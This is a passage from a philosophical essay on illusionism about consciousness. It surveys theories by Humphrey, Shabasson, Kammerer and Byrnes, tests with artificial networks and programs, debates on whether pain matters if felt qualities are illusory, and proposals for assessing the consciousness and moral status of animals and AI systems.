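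2. In later animals these responses became private. Instead of producing movement, they stayed within the brain.
3. There the outgoing response and the incoming signal began to affect each other, so activity went round in loops between motor and sensory areas and lasted longer than the stimulus.
4. Some loops settled into a stable, repeating pattern, which Humphrey named the "ipsundrum".
5. An animal that monitors this pattern gets the impression of a quality that belongs to no ordinary physical thing, in a moment that seems to have thickness.

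Humphrey distinguishes sensation, which represents how a creature feels about what is happening to its body, from perception, which represents the world. His main case is H.D., a woman blind since childhood who had eye surgery in her twenties. She learned to recognise objects and find her way by sight, but insisted that she was still blind and became depressed. Humphrey concludes that she had regained perception but not sensation, and that she missed the feel of seeing.

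H.D. is only one patient, and her depression has other possible causes. Sidney Bradford, whom the psychologist Richard Gregory studied after surgeons restored his sight at 52, also became depressed, although he had no doubt that he could see. H.D.'s insistence that she was blind is stronger evidence, but, as with people with blindsight, it is uncertain whether she really lacked visual experience.

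Step 5 is the least explained. Circuits in the spinal cord produce a repeating rhythm during walking, and nobody thinks of them as unearthly. Humphrey can reply that people do not monitor those circuits. But then the illusion has to come from the monitoring, and the theory must explain why a looping pattern should look otherworldly and not merely complicated.

Humphrey's theory offers a reason for the illusion to exist. He thinks that creatures who enjoy their sensations want to go on living to have more of them, and that people who project felt qualities onto the night sky or a meadow find the world more worth exploring. Frankish suspects instead that the illusion is a by-product of introspection and has no function. Humphrey now calls his view "phenomenal surrealism" because he does not think a brain makes a mistake when it represents what stimuli mean to it. Marcinčinová argues that this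 is compatible with illusionism, and she seems to be right, since being useful does not stop the illusion from being a fiction.

### An inference nobody notices

In *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Shabasson (2021) tries to derive the illusion from three hypotheses about the mind. Introspective opacity is the claim that people cannot observe how their brains classify their sensory states. The infallibility intuition is the sense that one cannot be wrong about such a classification. The justification constraint is the claim that anyone who makes a judgment believes, at least tacitly, that they have a justification for it. This is why "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe so" sounds absurd.

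Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato. Her brain enters the state that red things normally cause, and some process classifies it correctly, so that she is disposed to say that things look red to her. Shabasson thinks the following happens without her awareness:

1. She takes the judgment that things look red to her to be infallible. She can check whether the tomato is red by looking again, but a second look does not check whether it seemed red the first time.
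2. She takes the judgment to have a justification, so she assumes that something is present which guarantees its truth.
3. She cannot observe the neural properties that actually led to the judgment, so she infers some other property, which she calls felt redness.
4. She infers a different property when things look green. If one property, "gredness", lay behind both judgments, it would give her no more reason to judge that things look red than that they look green.
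5. To regard two simple properties as different, she must take herself to have compared what each is like. She is unaware of making any inference, so it seems to her that she is directly acquainted with both.

Shabasson's account explains several features people attribute to qualia. A person can describe the difference between a unicorn and a leprechaun, though neither exists, because she represents both. She cannot describe felt redness to someone blind from birth because, Shabasson argues, she has no representation of what it is like, only the conviction that she has one. On this account, felt redness also seems to have no parts because nothing in her mind represents any.

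This makes his theory unusual among illusionist ones. Balog and Levine asked how a brain could represent a quality that nothing has, and Frankish has only sketches of an answer. Shabasson denies that introspection represents such qualities at all. Someone who contemplates the felt redness of a tomato is, he says, "contemplating nothing whatsoever". People distinguish felt redness from felt green by what they associate with each, such as tomatoes or grass, and by the sensory states that lead to the inferences. On this theory, the richness of experience consists only of false conviction and real differences among sensory states. Realists will find this even harder to accept than a vivid misrepresentation.

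The comparison with belief also tests the theory. People cannot observe how they know they believe Paris is in France, and they assume they are justified in thinking so, yet they do not infer a felt quality of believing. Shabasson could answer that people can check such judgments, because someone may discover from her own behaviour that she does not believe what she professes. But people can check judgments about their emotions in the same way. A man may shout that he is not angry and later admit that he was, yet anger still seems to have a strong feel. Shabasson sets emotions aside as too complex for his purposes, so the theory explains colour, the case it was built for, better than it explains belief or emotion.

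### Why the illusion seems impossible

People who measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure readily accept that they misjudged the lengths, but illusionism has struck philosophers as "crazy" and "incoherent". In *Can you believe it?* (2018), Kammerer argued that existing illusionist theories, including Graziano's and Pereboom's, fail to explain this resistance. He calls the task of explaining it the illusion meta-problem.

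The difficulty of accepting illusionism goes beyond people's certainty about their experiences. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, points out that he is also very sure of having two hands, but can easily imagine hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he seems to have an experience of red but has none, he cannot form a clear idea of the situation. Mistaken judgements about experience are easier to imagine. In a well-known example, a blindfolded student at an initiation is told that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels something cold, judges that he is in pain, and then realises that it was an icicle. People cannot imagine that everything appeared to him just as if he were in pain when he was not.

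Kammerer's explanation is that an inborn system for understanding minds, which people apply to themselves as well as others, contains a false theory of experience. Its core is that things appear to a person because she undergoes inner states, and that what appears is whatever her inner state most resembles. Let r(X) be the inner state that, of all those she could be in, most resembles X. The theory then amounts to this:

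X appears to her if and only if she is in r(X).

If X is a red rose in front of her, r(X) is an experience of a red rose. She can be in that state when there is no rose, so people have no trouble with the idea of an illusory rose. Now let X be her own experience E. Nothing resembles E as much as E itself, so r(E) is E, and the rule becomes:

E appears to her if and only if she is in E.

Read from left to right, this means that she cannot seem to have an experience without having it. Read from right to left, it means that she cannot have an experience without it appearing to her. Philosophers associate these two doctrines about self-knowledge with Descartes, and Kammerer holds that people are born with concepts that imply them. Illusionism therefore sounds contradictory, but the contradiction disappears if "appears" has only the judging sense that illusionists intend.

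The derivation is valid, and it explains why the resistance is specific to experience. It also partly answers the objection that an illusion of pain would itself hurt, by explaining why the objection is so persuasive. Kammerer offers no experimental evidence for the inborn theory, but he argues that it is plausible because thinkers from Aristotle to Epicurus explained perception by resemblance, and because people's untaught physics contains similar errors, such as the belief that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it going.

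Some evidence may count against Kammerer's view. If Sytsma is right that many people think pain is in the injured foot and exists there whether or not anybody notices it, those people don't think pains must appear to their owners. Kammerer could reply that they are using "pain" for a condition of the foot, not an experience, in which case researchers would need to ask about experiences without using the word.

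Shabasson explains the resistance to illusionism differently. Most people can imagine living in a simulated world like that of the film *The Matrix*, but they reject the idea as wildly improbable. Their belief in felt qualities, by contrast, follows from premises they take to be certain, by a deduction they don't notice. He adds that someone who stops believing the Müller-Lyer lines differ in length can picture equal lines instead, but illusionism supplies no replacement picture.

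"Meta-Cartesianism", Kammerer's name for his later theory in *House of Mirrors* (2026), also fits his 2019 account well. Descartes thought the mind was transparent to itself, while a meta-Cartesian thinks only that the mind inevitably represents itself as transparent.

### A container and an agent

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, offers an explanation of the theatre in *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of online essays. He thinks the cortex learns models that predict its inputs, including inputs from the brain itself. These models are useful for prediction but need not be accurate. A silhouette of a spinning dancer, for example, can appear to turn clockwise or anticlockwise, because two models fit the same picture equally well.

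According to Byrnes, such models have to capture the fact that the cortex can entertain only one overall thought at a time, so people think of awareness as a space that holds one thing and then another. The models also have to explain why thoughts enter and leave this space, which people usually attribute to an agent inside who chooses, wants and pays attention. Byrnes calls this agent the homunculus. He thinks people attribute a kind of vital force to it because its behaviour keeps surprising them for reasons they cannot see. The space and the homunculus closely resemble the stage and spectator of the mental theatre.

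Byrnes supports the account with unusual states. In his view, someone who hears voices has a model that attributes some inner speech to a different agent, and some experienced meditators stop including the homunculus in theirs. If people are born with a fixed theory of their own minds, as Kammerer proposes, training should do little to change how experience strikes them, whereas if they learn it, different histories should produce different models. The meditators' reports favour learning, but only for the inner agent, because many who say that their sense of self has vanished also say that colours and sounds remain as vivid as ever. The account therefore explains the supposed spectator much better than it explains felt redness.

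### Programs with a model of themselves

In a 2021 paper, Wilterson and Graziano tested one part of the attention schema theory with an artificial neural network trained by trial and error to play a simple catching game. The network had to track a moving stimulus with a movable "spotlight" of attention. One version had access to a model of its own attention, while the other lacked the model but still received enough information to learn the game in principle. The network with the model learned to steer its spotlight and play, but its performance fell sharply when they disabled the model after training. The network that never had the model learned poorly.

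This supports step 2 of Graziano's account, that a model of attention is useful to whatever controls attention, but it does not test the step that matters most for illusionism. The network did not describe its attention to anyone, and the game did not require a model that made attention look like an immaterial grasp of things, since a fairly accurate model would have worked as well.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Buck Shlegeris worked from the other end in 2017. They wrote a small program whose output resembles what people say about experience. At its heart is a theorem prover, software that works out what follows from a set of premises. The design drew on Chalmers's early idea that a system which can tell its inner states apart, but cannot see how it does so, will treat them as basic qualities. It also drew on a theory Kammerer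 published in 2016, which people could state as a short argument:

1. Someone under an illusion of a thing is affected just as she would be if she perceived it correctly, but the thing is absent.
2. Anyone who correctly perceives her own experience is, among other things, having that experience.
3. So someone under an illusion of having an experience would be having it.
4. So nobody can be under an illusion of having an experience.

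A machine that accepted premises 1 and 2 would logically conclude that illusionism about itself is incoherent. This usefully shows that the conviction could arise in a system without felt qualities. But the programmers chose the premises to reach that conclusion, so the program shows that certain assumptions are enough to generate the talk without showing that human brains contain them. Chalmers calls it a very simple system with obvious limitations, and suggests that researchers build more sophisticated systems from well-motivated mechanisms and compare those systems' reports with human ones.

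### Machines that nobody taught

A match between a machine's claims about consciousness and people's means more if the machine did not copy them. Chalmers argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and be puzzled about it. He has since proposed looking for systems that report consciousness without having learned to do so from people. If such a system claimed that its colour states had a quality it could not put into words, researchers could examine its workings to find what produced the claim. That would give them a candidate explanation of why people make it. In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test of machine consciousness that also depends on keeping the machine from learning what people say about the subject.

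Language models do not meet this condition. Developers first train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing, including novels, diaries, medical histories and arguments about qualia. A model that predicts such text well will produce fluent sentences about the redness of red whether or not it has any mechanism like those that Graziano or Kammerer describe. Developers then train the model to answer as a particular kind of assistant, and often train it in what to say about itself. A model may deny having feelings because its developers rewarded denials, or express uncertainty because they rewarded that. Its claims and denials of feeling are therefore poor evidence about its inner workings.

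Removing philosophy books from the training text would not solve the problem, because ordinary writing is full of people describing what they see and feel and wondering whether others feel the same. A filter strict enough to exclude all this might leave a model without the vocabulary to report anything unusual about itself. Systems that learn mainly by acting in an environment and develop their own signals for their states would be better subjects, though researchers would have to work out what the signals meant.

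A positive result would not show that the machine was conscious. Chalmers draws the same lesson from Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's program, which mirrors some human reports but is so simple that most people would deny it feels anything. He thinks that if more capable programs follow the same pattern, researchers should be wary of using reports as a test for consciousness. How people ought to treat such machines is a further question about moral status.

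### Would a realist predict anything different?

Realists can accept every mechanism described here. Chalmers's favoured account includes simplified self-models, simple qualities and a sense of direct acquaintance. He describes it as neutral, because an illusionist can read it as describing the illusion and a realist can read it as describing how real consciousness seems. A realist who learned that damage to the attention schema removes reported awareness could say that the schema is part of what makes people conscious, or that it lets them notice experiences they would have without it.

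The mechanisms are a problem for some realists. Some dualists think that consciousness affects neurons in ways that no description of structure or function could capture. If neuroscientists traced every step from the eye to the statement "I have a subjective experience" and found nothing missing, those dualists would be wrong. Chalmers also argues, in what he calls the meta-problem challenge, that whatever a theory takes to be the basis of consciousness should help explain why people say they are conscious. Integrated information theory does badly on this challenge because it implies that a computer simulation of a brain could lack consciousness, even though the simulation would make the same reports for the same computational reasons. Integrated information then seems to play no essential part in producing the reports.

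Physicalists who identify felt qualities with the states that the self-model describes do not have this problem. They expect the same scans, effects of brain damage and machine reports as Graziano does. They disagree with him on the earlier question of whether a physical state that merely leads people to talk of felt qualities counts as a felt quality.

It is possible to put a rough figure on what success would be worth to illusionists. Suppose someone gives illusionism a probability of 5 per cent. Illusionism practically guarantees that a complete explanation of the reports exists which does not mention consciousness. Suppose she thinks the chance of this is 80 per cent if realism is true, since only some realists deny it. (Both figures are invented.) Learning that there is such an explanation should then raise her probability for illusionism to

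0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.062,

or about 6 per cent. The result is small because most realists expected the explanation too. Illusionists who hope that a working model will win the argument by itself are likely to be disappointed, unless the model also makes felt qualities look superfluous to people who began by taking them for granted.

Failure to reproduce human puzzlement about consciousness in machines would be much stronger evidence than success. If decades of work on self-models produced machines that could track their own attention, classify their own states and reason about their own minds, but none expressed anything like this puzzlement unprompted, illusionists would have to explain what their mechanisms had left out. Frankish accepts this kind of risk by treating illusionism as a research programme. He argues that while the neuroscience of consciousness is rudimentary, the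 rational policy is to distrust the intuition that felt qualities are real and find out how far the programme can go.

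## Pain, moral status and the minds of animals and machines

Most people think pain is bad because of how it feels. If illusionists are right, no pain has the awful feel that people think it has, and some critics conclude that pain would then not matter. Galen Strawson, whom Frankish quotes, wrote that on this view "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain".

Balog develops the objection with an imaginary scientist called Zombie-Mary. She is physically just like a human being and knows a vast amount about human bodies and brains, but she has never felt anything. When she sees a road accident, she feels no horror and no sadness. Balog's argument runs roughly as follows:

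1. People understand good and bad through ideas such as suffering and flourishing, and they understand those ideas through felt experience.
2. Zombie-Mary has no felt experience, so she cannot understand why pain is bad, and she cannot suffer or flourish herself.
3. If illusionism is true, everybody is like Zombie-Mary.
4. So if illusionism is true, nobody understands value and nobody has moral standing.

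Zombie-Mary is a physical duplicate of a human being, so she would not watch the accident unmoved. Her stomach would turn, she would run to help, and she might lie awake that night thinking about the driver. Premise 2 is easier to accept if one pictures a cold observer instead. Balog can reply that none of these reactions is horror unless Zombie-Mary feels it, but illusionists dispute exactly that, so the example doesn't give them a new reason to change their minds.

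Balog also expects belief in illusionism to make people care less about one another. She cites a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that the more capacity for experience people attributed to a creature, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. The study is weak evidence about illusionists, because they still say that people and dogs can be in pain. Balog accepts that if illusionism were true, people would have to put up with the moral consequences, so she does not mean her objection to show that it is false.

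### The patient who cannot move or remember

Frankish thinks pain is bad because of what it does to the creature that has it. Severe pain seizes attention, disrupts thought and activity, produces an overwhelming desire for relief, and makes people restless, anxious and afraid. He thinks these reactions, which he describes entirely by their functions, are bad in themselves, not because of any further harm they cause.

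Suppose an anaesthetist gives a patient drugs that paralyse her and stop her forming memories, but the painkiller doesn't work. The surgeon operates for an hour. The patient cannot wince or cry out, and afterwards she remembers nothing and behaves just as she did before. Almost everyone would say that she had a terrible hour, but if pain were bad only because of visible distress, lasting fear or the plans it spoils, nothing bad would have happened to her.

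Frankish's account leads to the same conclusion, because the drugs left most of her reactions intact. During the operation she can think of nothing but the pain, she is terrified, and she desperately wants it to stop. His account also explains why nobody worries much about a patient under a full anaesthetic, even if parts of her brain still respond to the surgery. Those responses don't hold her attention or make her want relief.

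Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, uses a similar case to support the opposite conclusion. Piotr wakes every night in excruciating pain, unable to move or speak, and by morning the episode has left no trace in his memory or dispositions. Kammerer thinks this makes it very intuitive that the pain is bad because of how it feels, since the case excludes most other explanations of its badness.

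Frankish replies that too many of Piotr's reactions remain. To isolate the feel, one would also have to remove his fear, his racing heart, his wish for relief and even his belief that he is in pain. Piotr would then be psychologically just like someone in no pain, yet still in agony. Frankish cannot imagine this, and adds that having the feel without the reactions doesn't strike him as worse than having the reactions without the feel. Like the story of the coffee tasters, this reply works well against anyone who thinks the feel can be separated from every reaction. A physicalist who identifies the feel with some of the reactions can agree with Frankish about both Piotr and the patient.

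### Would real felt pain be worse?

Kammerer is an illusionist too, but he doubts that illusionists can keep all their ordinary moral beliefs. An illusionist can think that felt pain would be bad if it existed, just as someone can think dragons would be frightening without believing in them, but she must then say how bad actual pain is.

An illusionist who thinks that only felt qualities could give anything value has to conclude that nothing is good or bad. She could instead allow that other things have value too, but Kammerer thinks it would be an "amazing coincidence" if pain without the felt quality were exactly as bad as pain with it. She will then probably have to say that pain, and so perhaps torture and factory farming, is less bad than people suppose. Her remaining option is to deny that felt qualities would have any value of their own, and then she must explain why nearly everyone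 thinks they would.

Kammerer compares Piotr with an imagined zombie twin, who has the same desires and judgments during the night but feels no pain. Kammerer has some sympathy for the twin but thinks Piotr's situation is worse.

Frankish takes the last option. He says that when he imagines Piotr's pain, he recalls the worst pain he has had and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a complex functional state, and the zombie twin is in exactly that kind of state. The only difference is the added thought, which doesn't make the pain any worse, so it is no coincidence that the two nights are equally bad. People judge the twin's night less bad because they picture a few items labelled "desire" and "judgment" instead of the enormously complicated state those labels stand for.

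Kammerer's strongest case against this kind of answer is a thought experiment about a man called Andrei, who feels pure bliss while his brain and all his functional states are the same as Piotr's. If the reactions were what mattered, Andrei's night would be as bad as Piotr's, which Kammerer finds intuitively unacceptable. But Andrei is desperate for the bliss to stop, and that is hard to keep in mind while imagining bliss, so the case is open to the same doubt as the zombie twin.

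Frankish's reply seems successful, because Kammerer's challenge is about what follows if illusionism is true. But Frankish has more trouble explaining how anyone knows that pain is bad. Many realists say that a person in pain can tell by attending to it. Illusionists think introspection systematically misdescribes pain, so Kammerer asks why they should trust introspection about whether pain is bad. Frankish answers that the belief that pain is bad is justified because the reactions that make pain bad reliably produce that belief. This assumes that those reactions are bad, and Kammerer asks what justifies this assumption. He considers whether people might learn that the reactions are bad through empathy, but notes that people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

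### Desires instead of feelings

Kammerer's later paper *Ethics without sentience* extends the problem to physicalists in general. Most philosophers who write about animals treat sentience, the capacity for felt experience, as what gives a creature its moral status. Kammerer compares this with relying on the will of God. People could agree that they must obey God's will while disagreeing about what it is and how anyone could know it.

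If strong illusionism is true, no creature is sentient in this sense. But Kammerer thinks physicalists who believe in felt experience must accept that it is not what it seems to be, which creates two difficulties. The first is that there may be no fact about which other animals have it. Suppose human experience is a particular way of broadcasting information around the brain. An octopus, most of whose nerve cells are in its arms, might broadcast information in a way that only partly resembles the human one. Complete knowledge of octopuses would not settle whether the resemblance is close enough, because people's idea of experience comes from introspecting their own and contains no rule for such cases. Kammerer thinks an arbitrary decision about what to call "experience" cannot determine how people ought to treat an animal.

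The other difficulty is justifying the belief that felt pain is bad. People are confident in this belief because they seem to grasp pain's badness directly. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, their confidence loses that special basis, and the belief becomes more like other moral convictions, which can be mistaken. Kammerer gives the example of the ancient Greeks, most of whom seem to have thought slavery was not bad in itself.

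Kammerer proposes that ethics could rest on desires. An animal's pain is then bad because the animal wants it to stop and it doesn't. Researchers can define desire by what it does and study what animals want by ordinary methods. Desires range in complexity from the simplest preferences, which on some views even bacteria have, to a person's wish that her love for someone should last. Kammerer would give more weight to the complex ones and would not look for another single property that separates creatures that matter from those that don't.

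The proposal has two weaknesses. First, if frustrated desires are what matter, an unconscious process in a fully anaesthetised patient might count as harming her a little if it involves something like a desire. Kammerer noted in the earlier paper that this would blur the contrast between conscious and unconscious pain. Second, people may think frustrated desires matter because frustration seems to hurt. Kammerer requires a concept of desire with no felt element, but he suspected in the earlier paper that people who think pain is bad because we dislike it are tacitly thinking of felt dislike. If so, illusionists need a new reason to care about desires, and he doesn't give one.

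Balog's view keeps the everyday explanation of why pain matters. But because she is a physicalist, she has to show that introspection can be trusted about an experience's value even though it doesn't reveal the experience's underlying nature. Frankish keeps almost every ordinary judgment about human pain but gives up the claim that anyone knows its badness by direct acquaintance. Kammerer keeps concern for animals and the possibility of ethics, but gives up both that claim and the special importance of sentience. He rejects the philosopher Peter Carruthers's suggestion that people who care about animals can keep their views unchanged, because he thinks they have lost part of their original reason for caring.

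### Where an octopus fits

Illusionists deny that anyone has felt qualities, octopuses included, which might seem to imply that animals are not conscious. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended illusionism against this charge and, according to Frankish, answered Kammerer along lines close to Frankish's own. On that approach, human pain is bad even though it has no felt qualities, so what matters about an octopus is whether it has states like the ones that make pain bad for people. Denying felt qualities is no reason to think it lacks such states.

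Dung and Kammerer have also debated whether sentience can still ground moral status. In his reply to Dung, *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024), Kammerer argues in terms of weak illusionism, although he prefers the strong kind. He says that the discussion could be recast in terms of the physical states that people mistake for felt ones, and that on some views the difference between weak and strong illusionism is only verbal.

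Frankish thinks illusionism helps us understand animal minds. If experience had an irreducibly private side, he argues, scientists could find only its outward signs and would have to guess which physical features accompany it. Evolution could not have tuned people's moral instincts to it either. He compares this view to the idea that money's value lies in a hidden essence only loosely connected to what money buys, and says nobody could build an economics on that basis.

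He would replace the question of whether a creature is conscious with a description of how it is conscious. Researchers would record its reactions to a standard range of stimuli, including its attention, motivation and bodily responses, and combine them into a profile. Each profile would have a place in a many-dimensional "consciousness space". Some creatures would have only minimal forms of consciousness, and others might have richer forms than human beings. Once researchers had fully described an octopus's capacities, there would be no further yes-or-no fact to discover about whether it is conscious. People would then ask what care the octopus needs, given what it can detect and how it reacts.

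Frankish denies that illusionists should draw a moral line between creatures that have the illusion of felt qualities and creatures that don't. He holds that the illusion is a set of beliefs about one's experiences and gives them no extra value. Reflecting on a pain can leave a creature worse off, for instance by adding worry about its health, or better off, by offering comfort that a simpler animal lacks.

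Frankish exaggerates the contrast with realism when he says that realists must draw a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures. This is true of realists who believe in irreducible subjectivity, which is how he defines realism. But physicalist realism seems to leave the boundary blurred, which is why Kammerer's octopus problem arises. Frankish also admits that no amount of research on profiles would settle how much an animal's suffering should weigh against people's own interests.

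An illusionist and a Darwinian realist can hold similar views on animals, as a recent exchange between Frankish and Walter Veit in *Adaptive Behavior* shows. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, Veit, the realist, distinguishes several dimensions of consciousness and traces them to a system for registering things as good or bad, which early animals evolved to help them choose between actions. Frankish (2026), in *Closing the Cartesian bureau de change*, counts Veit among the "post-Cartesian" theorists, who treat consciousness as a complex functional state open to ordinary scientific study. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, defends his account against Frankish and three other critics.

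Their remaining disagreement seems to be mostly over whether to keep words such as "qualia". Either could study an octopus by finding out what it seeks and avoids, and how it trades one good against another.

### Assessing machines

A machine's claims about its own consciousness are poor evidence if it learned them from people, so researchers need other grounds for judging it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, sorts theories of consciousness by the level of a system's organisation on which consciousness depends in each theory. The levels are outward behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the workings of a living organism, and the organism's relations with its environment. For each level, the report lists indicators and examines how far current AI systems show them.

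A statistical model then combines these assessments with how much confidence the assessor has in each level. A simplified example with invented figures shows why the confidence matters. Suppose that a language model scores 0.9 on computation and 0.05 on organismic features. Someone who puts 80 per cent of her confidence in computation and 20 per cent in the organism gets

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

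Someone with the opposite confidence gets 0.22 from the same evidence. In the report's illustrations, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how much the probability depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

Researchers who propose indicators of consciousness in machines try to make room for illusionism among the theories they survey. They say illusionists still distinguish processing that gives a system the impression of having experiences, when the "lights are on", from processing that doesn't, and that researchers could look for this difference in machines. This fits Frankish's view badly, because he denies that consciousness is an inner light that is either on or off. He would have little use for a single probability that a program is conscious,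 but he could still read the indicators as a profile and leave out the final average.

Anil Seth, who co-wrote the report, takes a firmer position elsewhere. With Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory, he argued in *Nature* in 2026 that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should by default treat it as not conscious. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), a reply published in December, describes their three lines of argument. Seth, Block and Tononi distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They also worry that concern for AI will draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

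Fleming, whose earlier work measured how well people judge their own performance, objects mainly to the first argument. Seth, Block and Tononi count anything a system does as intelligence, so any capacity a psychologist could measure in a machine is evidence only of intelligence. Fleming thinks this rules out machine consciousness by definition. Scientists have compared conscious with unconscious processing in humans and linked consciousness to functions such as making information widely available, monitoring one's own thinking, and controlling one's actions. Researchers could look for the same functions in machines.

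He agrees that fluent language misleads people. Few are tempted to think that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is conscious. Fleming expects tests to expose some imitations of consciousness, just as adding a row to a chessboard can expose a program that only seems to understand chess.

Fleming's objection to the first argument is persuasive, but it doesn't address the other two, and he doesn't try to answer them at length. Illusionists have particular reason to agree with him, because they deny that there is a consciousness separate from everything a system does. Agreeing with him doesn't commit them to conscious machines. Frankish says that fine biological details may matter a great deal to the mind, as long as they matter because of what they do. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and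 he could be right if living tissue does something that computer chips don't. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

### Status without consciousness

Some philosophers think we can decide how to treat animals and machines without first knowing whether they are conscious. In a commentary on invertebrates, Neil Levy accepts that one can reasonably doubt whether insects and other arthropods have felt experiences. But he argues that mental states that may lack felt qualities can still contribute much to a creature's moral standing, and that there is less reason to doubt that arthropods have such states.

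Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that an AI system that felt nothing could still be a person with valid claims on others. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that, for the purposes of justice, a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, a view of what is worth pursuing in life). In their view, neither capacity requires sentience. They don't think current systems have these capacities or that future ones will acquire them by accident, but they think developers may soon be able to build them in.

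Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not rely on illusionism, but their account would suit an illusionist. If strong illusionism is true, no human is sentient in their sense, so a definition of personhood that required sentience would exclude everyone. Their account is less useful for explaining what we owe an octopus, or a patient in pain on an operating table, whose claim on the surgeon has nothing to do with her sense of justice. They acknowledge this limit and say that obligations to animals might rest on sentience, which an illusionist would have to replace with something like aversion or desire.

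Fleming suggests that moral status might depend on biology itself, meaning the frailty of living things, their need to keep their bodies in balance, and their struggle to stay intact. He thinks people may come to accept that machines have the functions they associate with consciousness and still not grant them moral status. A program with both of Rawls's capacities and no body to maintain would count as a person for Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, but might have no moral standing under Fleming's suggestion, even if everybody agreed about how it worked.
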